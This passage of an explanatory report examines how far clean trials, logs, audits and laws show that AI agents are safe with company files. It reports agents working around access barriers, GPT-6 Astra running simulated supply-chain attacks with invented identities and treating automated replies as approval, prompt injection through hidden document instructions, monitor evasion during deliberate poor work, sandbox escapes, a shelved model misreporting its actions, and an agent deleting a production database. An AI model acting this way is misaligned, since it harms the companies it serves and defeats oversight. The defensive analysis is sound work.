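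OpenAI also measured how often models look for a way around a barrier, such as an "access denied" error. With no outside safeguards and at the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of these situations had low stakes. But an agent that can't open a payroll folder may look for another copy of the data, so a company should also check the permissions on copies.

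### The supply-chain attacks in AISI's simulation

In one of OpenAI's tests, models faced very difficult ExploitGym tasks and could cheat by attacking a planted system that was off limits. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 55.4% of runs, and Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a much worse result from a version of Astra it tested before the public release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that in 29.2% of runs the model completed a supply-chain attack, which means getting malicious code into software that other people use. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5, although AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

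AISI gave the models hard cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Other language models simulated every response, so the attacks reached no real system. Astra invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews.

Astra attacked much less often when its instructions were clearer. In AISI results that OpenAI published earlier in September, it attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled out that access more explicitly. Neither OpenAI's card nor the Help Net Security article explains how these figures relate to the 29.2%.

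None of these rates applies directly to an office, because the models were already working on an attack exercise, whereas an agent sorting invoices has no reason to break into anything. AISI based the scenario on earlier incidents and switched off the cyber classifiers, the software that normally blocks hacking. It considers the main limitation to be that Astra often suspected its surroundings were simulated and might have behaved differently if it had believed they were real.

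However, the classifiers would do little to prevent ordinary damage to files. They look for hacking, and an agent with its user's permissions can delete a folder without hacking anything. A company that lets software answer an agent's permission requests could also find that the agent takes an automated reply as approval. Astra often asked before attacking and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when its reasoning noted that the reply was probably automated.

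The two tests also show that a zero in one test is weak evidence about the result of another. Both gave Astra a very difficult task and a chance to go beyond its scope. OpenAI acknowledges that its own result covers only two planted services and is limited evidence about other tasks.

### Instructions hidden in documents

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated an attack in a situation close to that of an office worker with a folder of files. It placed a document with hidden instructions in a folder connected to Claude Cowork. The agent then sent private data out through Anthropic's own web address, which Cowork's network rules allowed. According to VentureBeat, the attack worked with Claude Haiku and with Opus 4.5, Anthropic's most capable model at the time. The demonstration showed that the attack was possible but did not measure how often it would work, and Anthropic has since released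 newer models.

To measure how often attacks succeed, both OpenAI and Anthropic use attacks collected by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems' resistance to attack. OpenAI's version contains 1,810 attacks on agents that write code, use tools or operate a computer. The main result is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds in a given scenario. The Claude figures below come from The Decoder, except those for Opus 4.6, an older model, which come from Anthropic's own test as quoted by SuperAlign, a personal blog.

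| Agent | Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra with safeguards, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's attacks | 15 | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, safeguards off | 1 | 17.8% |
| The same, safeguards off | 200 | 78.6% |
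| The same, safeguards on | 200 | 57.1% |

The newer models resist these attacks much better than their predecessors. Comparisons between the two companies are less reliable, because they may have used different attacks or settings.

The result depends strongly on how many attempts an attacker gets. In OpenAI's internal test, Astra resisted 99.79% of individual attacks. Gray Swan's test allowed an attacker 15 tries with different material, and the failure rate was 8.5%. The second figure is more relevant to an organisation that receives documents from strangers, because an attacker can send more than one file.

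The Decoder reports that no attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in a browser test, but only with Auto Mode on. This feature, found in products such as Cowork, scans incoming data for hidden instructions and blocks dangerous actions. A company that turns it off can't rely on that result.

Rates for a model may also miss flaws in the product around it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found two ordinary software vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). They seemed useless to an attacker at first, but when CAISI combined them with a prompt injection, the attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems available to the agent and impersonated the user on websites where they were logged in.

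### What a trial without harm proves

A company can avoid some of these problems by testing the actual product on its own work. Suppose it runs n sessions and finds no harm. Let p be the chance that a session causes harm. If the sessions are independent, the chance that all n are clean is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean trial would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

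Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. For 10,000 clean sessions, it is 0.03%.

A firm that runs 10,000 sessions a day could therefore still have about three harmful ones every day. That is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But a manager who hears "ten thousand sessions and not one problem" would probably not expect that record to allow for three harmful sessions a day.

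The calculation assumes that the company notices every harm. If its review catches only a share d of them, the chance of finding a harm in any session is p × d. The equation becomes (1 − pd)^n = 0.05, and the bound rises to about 3/(nd). The table shows the results for a firm with 10,000 sessions a day.

| Clean sessions in the trial | Upper bound if review catches every harm | Harmful sessions a day at that bound | Harmful sessions a day if review catches half |
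|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 300 | 600 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 | 60 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 3 | 6 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Few organisations know d, but they can estimate it by secretly adding harmful changes to the trial's output and counting how many the reviewers find. If they find 10 out of 20, the best estimate is 0.5. With so few examples, d could easily be as low as 0.3, which would raise the bound for 10,000 clean sessions to 0.1%, or ten harmful sessions a day.

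The probability of detecting a harm, d, also depends on the type of harm. A missing folder is easy to notice, but an unnecessary read of a confidential file leaves no trace in the finished work. Unless the company records file openings, d is close to zero for such reads, and the trial gives no useful upper bound on how often they happen, however many sessions it includes.

Automated review can also miss subtle misbehaviour. In tests where OpenAI told Astra to attack the planted system, a monitor that could read both the model's reasoning and its actions caught every successful attack. When OpenAI told Astra to do deliberately poor work on programming tasks, the first layer of OpenAI's production monitor caught fewer than half the cases, and only 2.1% when OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to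 write incriminating information in its reasoning. A company therefore can't assume that a monitor will catch subtle attacks as often as it catches obvious ones.

### Are the sessions independent?

Ten thousand clean sessions may provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent tests would. Suppose 100 employees each run the same invoice task 100 times, and whether the agent causes harm depends entirely on how an employee has arranged their folders. The trial then tests only 100 arrangements, so the upper bound on the risk of harm for a new employee is about 3%, not 0.03%.

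The Opus 4.6 results show this effect in a real test. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed. The measured rate of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder to attack than others.

The same question applies to OpenAI's tests of dots, always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra and launched on 29 September. An automated attacker wrote a malicious email, then repeatedly observed the response and improved the email. None of its 2,638 attempts succeeded. If the attempts were independent, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 0.11% per attempt. But they belonged to only 100 chains, and the attempts within a chain were versions of the same email. If we count each chain as one test, the bound is about 3% per chain.

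Human testers found weaknesses in dots. OpenAI changed its confirmation policy in response, but the system card states that the company is still addressing known vulnerabilities. The attacks typically needed a lot of preparation and either very permissive instructions from the user or advanced techniques, and they were often hard to reproduce. The automated attacker's clean record did not rule out such attacks, because the attacker had tested only the kinds of email it could write.

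### When the model or the work changes

The calculation also assumes that the model stays the same. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in ChatGPT and Codex in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor in internal tests and tended to act beyond its authorised scope without checking back. In some tests it also described its actions inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope, authorisation and communication with users.

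This regression happened even though the model had improved in other ways. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, it was less prone to "model laziness", the tendency to put in less effort when a task becomes difficult. OpenAI had to weigh persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. Persistence helps an agent finish a long task, but it can also lead the agent to look for a way around a locked folder.

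The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release. A customer can learn less from it about the models that pass, because none of these press accounts gives the rate of unauthorised actions, the number of tests or the standard that GPT-6.1 missed.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*. That was 75 days after it launched GPT-6 Astra. A firm running 100 sessions a day would have collected 7,500 by then, enough to put an upper bound of 0.04% on the failure rate if none had failed, just as a new model arrived. The firm could keep the old model for a while, but it would pay more, since OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists input and output prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra.

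The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that the new models performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more awareness of being tested. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because such tests become more misleading as models improve. That argument may be too pessimistic for routine file work, but the change in reporting matters to any company whose reviewers rely on the agent's closing message. Leaving out obstacles lowers d, even if the agent does no more harm than before.

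Old sessions still provide some evidence about a new model, especially if the developer's tests show little change, but they can't simply be counted together with the new ones. For the 3/n bound to apply, a company has to restart its count after each model update and after a major change to the harness, the agent's permissions or its standing instructions.

The tasks have to stay similar as well. In another test of dots, OpenAI gave agents a series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority often changed without explicit notice. With five tasks between the first and the last, 8.6% of runs contained a moderate breach of scope, such as carrying information between unrelated tasks. With ten, 19.7% did. OpenAI found no severe breaches. A trial of short sessions could therefore look much cleaner than later use in which the same agent works all week.

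Hostile documents are the biggest problem for the calculation because an attacker can change the rate of harmful sessions. Suppose one session in 1,000 opens a document with hidden instructions, and the instructions work one time in ten. That makes one session in 10,000 harmful, so a trial of 10,000 sessions has a 37% chance of being clean. An attacker then sends such a document to the whole firm, and half of the next day's 10,000 sessions open it. The instructions still work only one time in ten, but the firm has about 500 harmful sessions that day, whereas a clean trial would have given an upper bound of three per 10,000.

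If nobody attacked the agent during the trial, a clean result provides no evidence about how it responds to prompt injection. To test this, the company has to add hostile documents itself, in a copy of the folder filled with invented data, and report those results separately from the ordinary sessions.

### Limiting the worst outcome

A company may not be able to measure the rate p well enough, but it can still give access if the worst result of a session is acceptable.

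Suppose an agent can change only a folder of drafts that contains nothing confidential, and a machine the agent can't access saves a copy every hour. If the agent destroys the folder, the employee loses at most an hour's work and spends perhaps 15 minutes restoring the files. If this happened in three of a firm's 10,000 daily sessions, the firm would lose less than four hours of work a day. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would lose less than 40.

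The company can also test these limits by telling the agent to open a file outside the folder, and by deleting a test folder to see whether the backup restores it. A few such tests can show more about the worst outcome than thousands of clean sessions, because a correctly set permission blocks the same request whether the agent made it by mistake or because of a prompt injection.

Instructions and monitoring don't provide the same assurance. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI's guide to GPT-6.2 suggests telling the model to check in before irreversible or destructive actions. This is sensible, but it only works if the model follows the instruction. OpenAI's monitoring of Astra runs alongside the agent and can pause a conversation, but the company warns that the monitoring may miss harmful behaviour or intervene too late.

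The strongest objection to relying on limits is that capable agents may be able to break them. On Sandbox Bench, an OpenAI test of breaking through software barriers, Astra succeeded against 10 of 22 targets, compared with one for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that sandboxing may become less reliable as models get better at escaping. An agent that can escape a sandbox will rarely have a reason to do so while sorting drafts, but a prompt injection could supply one. The separate backup is therefore still needed when the agent runs in a sandbox on the employee's computer.

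A limit on each session also doesn't limit the total damage. If one hostile document reaches thousands of employees, the company may have to restore thousands of folders on the same morning. It should check whether its backup system could do that and whether someone can stop all the agents at once.

For work that needs confidential files, the company can still restrict where the agent may send data, but it can't reduce the worst outcome to an hour's lost work. The estimated rate of harm then matters much more, and trials measure that rate least well for disclosure. A company that starts an agent on harmless drafts and sees 10,000 clean sessions has good evidence for giving it more drafts, but weak evidence about what it would do with the payroll.

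## What guides, auditors and laws ask an organisation to show

The main guides, certificates and laws on AI agents don't set a maximum rate of harm for agents that work on a company's payroll. They mostly call for records of what agents do and the ability to stop them. Few deal directly with which files an agent has read, which is the hardest thing to establish afterwards.

### OpenAI's minimum record

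OpenAI's August 2026 guide for enterprises has an unusually specific list. For each agent, a company should collect at least:

- the person or system that started the work, the agent's identity and the task
- the relevant context and policy, with as little sensitive content as possible
- the tool action and its destination
- the approvals required, and any decision to allow or block the action
- the result of the action and its material effect
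- a link to the company's other security logs

The information comes from the gateway that checks an agent's requests to company systems, the computer the agent runs on, and the harness.

One of OpenAI's examples shows why the record should include the agent's task. An agent that processes invoices notices that the company's document-signing subscription is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that it can keep working. The supplier and amount may be within the agent's limits, but nobody asked it to sign a contract. A payment log with the date, supplier and amount would look normal to anyone who didn't know the task.

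A company could collect everything on the list and still not know whether an agent opened the payroll file, because the list includes tool actions and material effects but not file openings. OpenAI doesn't say how long to keep the records. The list also doesn't require protecting them from later changes, although OpenAI includes tampering with audit evidence among the failures a company should test for.

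OpenAI recommends that a company pass an "expansion gate" before giving an agent more access. The company should write down how the agent could plausibly fail or be abused, what can influence its decisions, and which sensitive actions need approval. It should also confirm that someone has approved the extra authority and that its monitoring and recovery plans still work. Before an agent gets broad autonomy, OpenAI recommends practising the response to an attempted transfer of sensitive data.

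Under this condition, a company needs evidence that its limits work, which is more useful than a record of sessions without problems. But OpenAI sets no threshold for that evidence, so two companies with the same evidence could make opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the guide.

OpenAI's warning that difficult controls can push employees towards less supervised tools is plausible, but it also suits the company's interest in selling agents. The guide makes whoever deployed an agent responsible for the outcome. Where a provider runs the controls, customers "should understand what evidence it can provide", but the guide doesn't commit the provider to supplying any. The list doesn't favour OpenAI's products, though, and a customer of any vendor could use it.

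### What NIST and the Singapore Consensus add

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which does not sell AI agents, sets out ten principles in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). They draw on more than 600 responses to an earlier NIST paper, and Biometric Update summarises them in *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and its access should be minimal, temporary and easy to revoke. Its actions should be logged in a tamper-evident record that it cannot alter.

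That last principle adds the protection missing from OpenAI's list, although even a perfect hash chain can't reveal an action that was never logged. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle, and it has not yet published its practical guide.

An earlier NIST post, from August, covered agents on people's own computers. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, NIST warned against giving such an agent all the rights of its user's account, because the agent can then impersonate the user across a wide range of actions. It also warned that people who receive constant approval requests may start agreeing without reading them. A logged approval therefore doesn't prove that anyone considered the action. For example, an employee who approves 200 requests in an hour spends an average of 18 seconds at most on each.

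More than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, worked on the 2026 Singapore Consensus. Its auditability principle covers more than OpenAI's list. Besides tool calls and results, developers should record how an agent broke its goal into steps, which plans it rejected and how retrieved information influenced its decisions. Users should also be able to inspect what the agent did for them. Cowork's session transcripts would not fully meet this standard because they leave out the model's reasoning.

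Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) reviewed 89 sources in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* and concluded that a person should also be able to contest what an agent did with their authority. They found few documented deployments that reliably made every consequential action contestable, traceable to a person and limited to what that person had delegated.

All these texts are voluntary, and they adapt older security practice more than they replace it. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that most respondents to a NIST consultation wanted this approach. NIST and two other US agencies have issued separate practices for handling AI incidents, but these are for developers training and evaluating advanced models, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.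 A company using a finished agent has to adapt them itself.

### What SOC 2 and AIUC-1 attest

A company that asks a software vendor for proof of security will often receive a SOC 2 report, an independent accountant's examination of the vendor's controls. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) sets the criteria. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, and the vendor can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

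An agent vendor's Type 2 report might show that only authorised staff could open stored transcripts, but it would not show what an agent did on a customer's drive. Many reports also list controls the customer must operate, such as closing the accounts of people who leave, and the vendor's auditor doesn't check whether each customer operates them. Agent-specific risks such as prompt injection fall outside SOC 2, according to *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*.

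AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents launched in 2025 by the start-up Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is meant to cover those risks. An accredited auditor reviews the agent's production code, configuration and logs, according to Sensiba (2026), one of the audit firms. AIUC tests the agent with thousands of hostile prompts and issues the certificate. It repeats its tests every quarter, according to Schellman (2026), the standard's first auditor.

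As evidence that testers have tried to misdirect the agent, an AIUC-1 certificate is therefore better than a SOC 2 report. But the vendor chooses the auditor and decides which agent, tools and data the audit covers. Quarterly tests can also miss a change of model, because developers sometimes release new models less than three months apart.

Critics also point to a conflict of interest. AIUC writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. *What to Make of AIUC-1* compares this to the credit rating agencies that took payment from the companies they rated before the 2008 financial crisis. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money if certified agents caused harm. That gives AIUC a good reason to be careful with agents it insures, but a weaker one with agents it only certifies.

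In October 2026 the AICPA and AIUC announced a joint certification, which they call the first comprehensive, independent review of business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*, 2026). It combines SOC 2 with AIUC-1, according to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026). A month later the accounting software company BlackLine said it had become the first "agentic financial operations platform" with AIUC-1 certification (Bramwell, *BlackLine Achieves AIUC-1 Certification*, 2026). An accounts department could use that certificate when judging BlackLine's agents, but it would not be evidence about a different desktop agent reading the same invoices from a shared drive.

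### When the EU AI Act requires logs

The European Union's AI Act has binding rules on logs, but only for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Three articles divide up the work:

- **Article 12** requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates.
- **Article 19** requires the provider, usually the developer, to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
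- **Article 26** requires the organisation using the system to keep the logs under its own control for at least six months. It must also monitor the system and assign people to oversee it.

Article 12 lists in detail what to record for only one kind of high-risk system, remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. For other high-risk systems, the records have to suit the system's purpose, so the article doesn't automatically require a list of every file an agent opens. Microsoft Purview's default retention period of 180 days is slightly shorter than the six months that Articles 19 and 26 require.

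The AI Act's high-risk duties were postponed in 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for certain sensitive uses, including recruitment, education and deciding whether a person can get credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* is therefore too broad when it states that the Act will make audits of AI's actions compulsory in December 2027.

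An agent that sorts invoices or drafts letters normally belongs to neither group, but its use may be high-risk if a manager asks it to rank job applicants or judge employees' performance from their files. Under Article 25, a company that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, which are heavier than a user's.

The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, covers personal data in the files even when the AI Act's logging duties do not apply. If such data leaks, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to notify the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The company must also describe the breach as far as it can, which is difficult if nobody knows what the agent read.

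### An agent for the accounts department

Suppose a company's accounts department has a shared drive with 60,000 files on the company's own server. The drive holds supplier invoices, bank statements, contracts and payroll, as well as folders that nobody has opened for years. The head of accounts wants an agent to match invoices with payments. She asks for the agent to have access to the whole drive because people often save documents in the wrong place.

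The agent would run on employees' Windows laptops under their own logins. Its vendor supplies session transcripts like those in Anthropic's Compliance API, and the company collects the agent's event stream. The table applies OpenAI's list to the request.

| What to record | Evidence available today | Who holds it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, agent and task | The user's identity and prompt in the transcript; an account name in the server's log | Vendor; IT department | The agent's own identity on the server, and a reliable link from each file opening to a task |
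| Context and policy | The text the agent received; its current permission settings | Vendor; IT department | The contents of PDFs, and the settings as they were on the day |
| Action and destination | Tool calls; file openings on the server, if IT has turned on auditing; network logs | Vendor; IT department | The files behind a script's single tool call, unless the server recorded them; the content of encrypted traffic |
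| Approvals | Events showing whether a person or a setting allowed a tool call | IT department | What the person saw before approving, and often the data owner's permission for the whole project |
| Result and effect | Tool results; backups; entries in the accounting system | Vendor; IT and accounts departments | The effect of a read, and what happened to data after it left the company |
| Link to other logs | User names, times and session identifiers | Vendor; IT department | One identifier that appears in both the transcript and the server's log |

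The missing PDF contents matter more here than in most departments because many invoices are PDFs. If a supplier's invoice contained hidden instructions, the transcript might show the agent suddenly looking for bank details, but only a placeholder for the text that caused it. The company would need to keep the original invoice to see what happened.

The IT department can easily close some of these gaps. It can turn on file auditing before the agent starts, save a dated copy of the settings whenever they change, keep the head of accounts' request with the approval, and give the agent its own account on the server. Linking every file opening to a task is harder. Until a product can do that, the company could run one task at a time under the agent's account, which would slow the work but make the server's log much easier to interpret.

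### The whole drive, one folder or read-only copies

If this month's invoices and bank statements come to 2,000 files, an agent matching invoices with payments needs only those, not 60,000. The company could put them in one folder that the agent can edit, or give the agent read-only copies and have it write its results elsewhere.

| | Whole drive | One folder with write access | Read-only copies |
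|---|---|---|---|
| Files the agent can read | 60,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Originals it can damage | All 60,000 | 2,000 | None |
| Data it could disclose | Payroll, contracts, invoices and bank details | Invoices and bank details | Invoices and bank details |
| Main cost | Wide exposure, and a large search after an incident | Employees must add missing documents | The same, and the copies go out of date |

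Read-only copies protect the originals, but the copied data is just as confidential, and the company then has a second set of files to secure and delete. A single folder is simpler to manage, and a recent backup would limit the damage from a mistaken edit.

Either limit has to apply on the server, because a setting in the harness may not stop a script that runs under an employee's login. If the agent had a separate server account with access only to the chosen folder, the server would stop scripts running under that account from opening files elsewhere. An investigator would also have good evidence that the agent didn't use that account to read the payroll.

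The strongest reason for granting access to the whole drive is that some documents are misplaced. If 5% of the 2,000 files have a matching document somewhere else, and an employee needs three minutes to find and add each one, that is 100 documents and five hours of work a month. Those five hours matter, but the company might avoid most of that work by also opening the purchase orders folder, and saving them doesn't justify access to the payroll.

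An agent with access to the whole drive may also be able to get into other systems, because old folders can contain passwords and access keys. Clubic reports that in April 2026 a coding agent working in a test environment at PocketOS ran into a login error, found a key unrelated to its task, and used it to delete the company's production database and backups in nine seconds. An organisation should search a folder for credentials before giving an agent access to it.

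In this example, the company should start with the copies or the single folder. Before adding purchase orders, it can put a hidden instruction in a test invoice, try to open the payroll from the agent's account, and practise stopping the agent. The drill should also test revoking access, which OpenAI points out is a separate operation, because an access token already issued to another service may still work after the task ends.

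### How many companies could produce this evidence

On 29 September 2026, Delinea (2026) published surveys of 2,254 IT and security leaders and 2,250 other employees in eight countries, all at organisations that use AI and have at least 500 employees. Nearly all the leaders' organisations had a written policy on what data AI tools could access, but only 36% of the leaders said they could always trace an access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it.

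About 51% of organisations check AI access against their policy in real time, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done*. The last time an agent exceeded its scope, fewer than one in five noticed while it was happening. Delinea reports that 55% took a day or longer to notice.

Delinea benefits from alarming results because it sells the remedy its report recommends, software that checks an agent's authority each time it acts. The report says 87% of leaders had seen an AI tool or agent access sensitive data beyond its scope in the past year, but that figure includes suspected cases. Clubic reports that about three quarters of those respondents had confirmed a case, which would be roughly 65% of the whole sample. The survey also covers all kinds of AI tools, not only desktop agents. The 36% includes only companies that said they could always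 trace accesses, so a company that could trace 95% of them would not count.

In another vendor's survey, Cequence Security's *New Cequence & EMA Research* (2026), only 34% of organisations checked an agent's authority at the moment it attempted an action. Delinea's figure was higher, at 51%, but the surveys used different questions and samples, and Cequence, like Delinea, sells protection for agents. The two results are better evidence that many companies lack such checks than of either exact percentage.

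Finance departments may be overconfident about their records. In October Delinea (2026) published a separate survey of 1,000 senior finance leaders in the US and UK. Of those whose organisations used AI in critical business applications, 84% reported at least one problem with it in the past year. The problems ranged from incorrect transactions to actions that nobody could trace or explain, so the figure doesn't show how common untraceable actions were. Of all respondents, 95% were confident that their access controls would satisfy an outside auditor, yet 26% reported the same audit findings in consecutive years.

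### The privacy cost of complete logs

A complete log would help the accounts department investigate an incident, but it would also contain personal information about the department's employees. Their prompts could show when each person works, which tasks they find difficult and what they think of a colleague. Someone might ask the agent to help with a sick note or a complaint about a manager. If employees know that the company keeps these records, some may switch to personal accounts, and the company would have no transcripts of those sessions.

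The log is also a new target for thieves. Salaries, bank details and contract terms are normally kept in separate folders, but a log with full content may gather them in one place. The people who review the log can read them too, including people who have no access to the original files. If the company used AI to judge employees' performance from the log, that use could be high-risk under the AI Act.

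OpenAI says useful evidence "does not require indiscriminate collection of content". It recommends keeping references and details of decisions, and minimising or protecting the content. The company's log would record that the agent opened version 14 of payroll.xlsx at 14.10 for the overtime task, and would include a fingerprint of the file instead of a copy. An authorised investigator could open version 14 if necessary.

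This works only while version 14 exists, so it fails if the server keeps only the latest version or someone deletes the file. A reference to the whole workbook also doesn't show which rows reached the model. If the agent sent a summary to an outside address, the summary wouldn't match a fingerprint of the original, so the investigator couldn't identify the source from the fingerprint alone.

Leaving out prompts does more harm, because if the company wrongly suspects an employee of asking for the salaries, she loses her best evidence. Privacy rules that protect her from routine monitoring could therefore make it harder for her to clear her name.

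References can also reveal information. Anyone who sees a file called "Disciplinary hearing, J. Smith" in a log learns about the hearing without opening the file. Fingerprints (hashes) of short entries are unsafe too. If a log contained an ordinary hash of one salary, someone could hash every whole number up to 200,000 in about a second and see which matched. Hashing the whole file makes guessing much harder, and so does adding a secret key to the calculation.

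A company can reduce the loss by keeping the two kinds of record for different periods. The accounts department might keep references for a year and full transcripts for 60 days, require two people to open a transcript, and log who opened it. It would still lose the prompts for any case discovered after 60 days. With that limit, OpenAI would have had only six days left to read the Medicare transcript when it discovered the breach.
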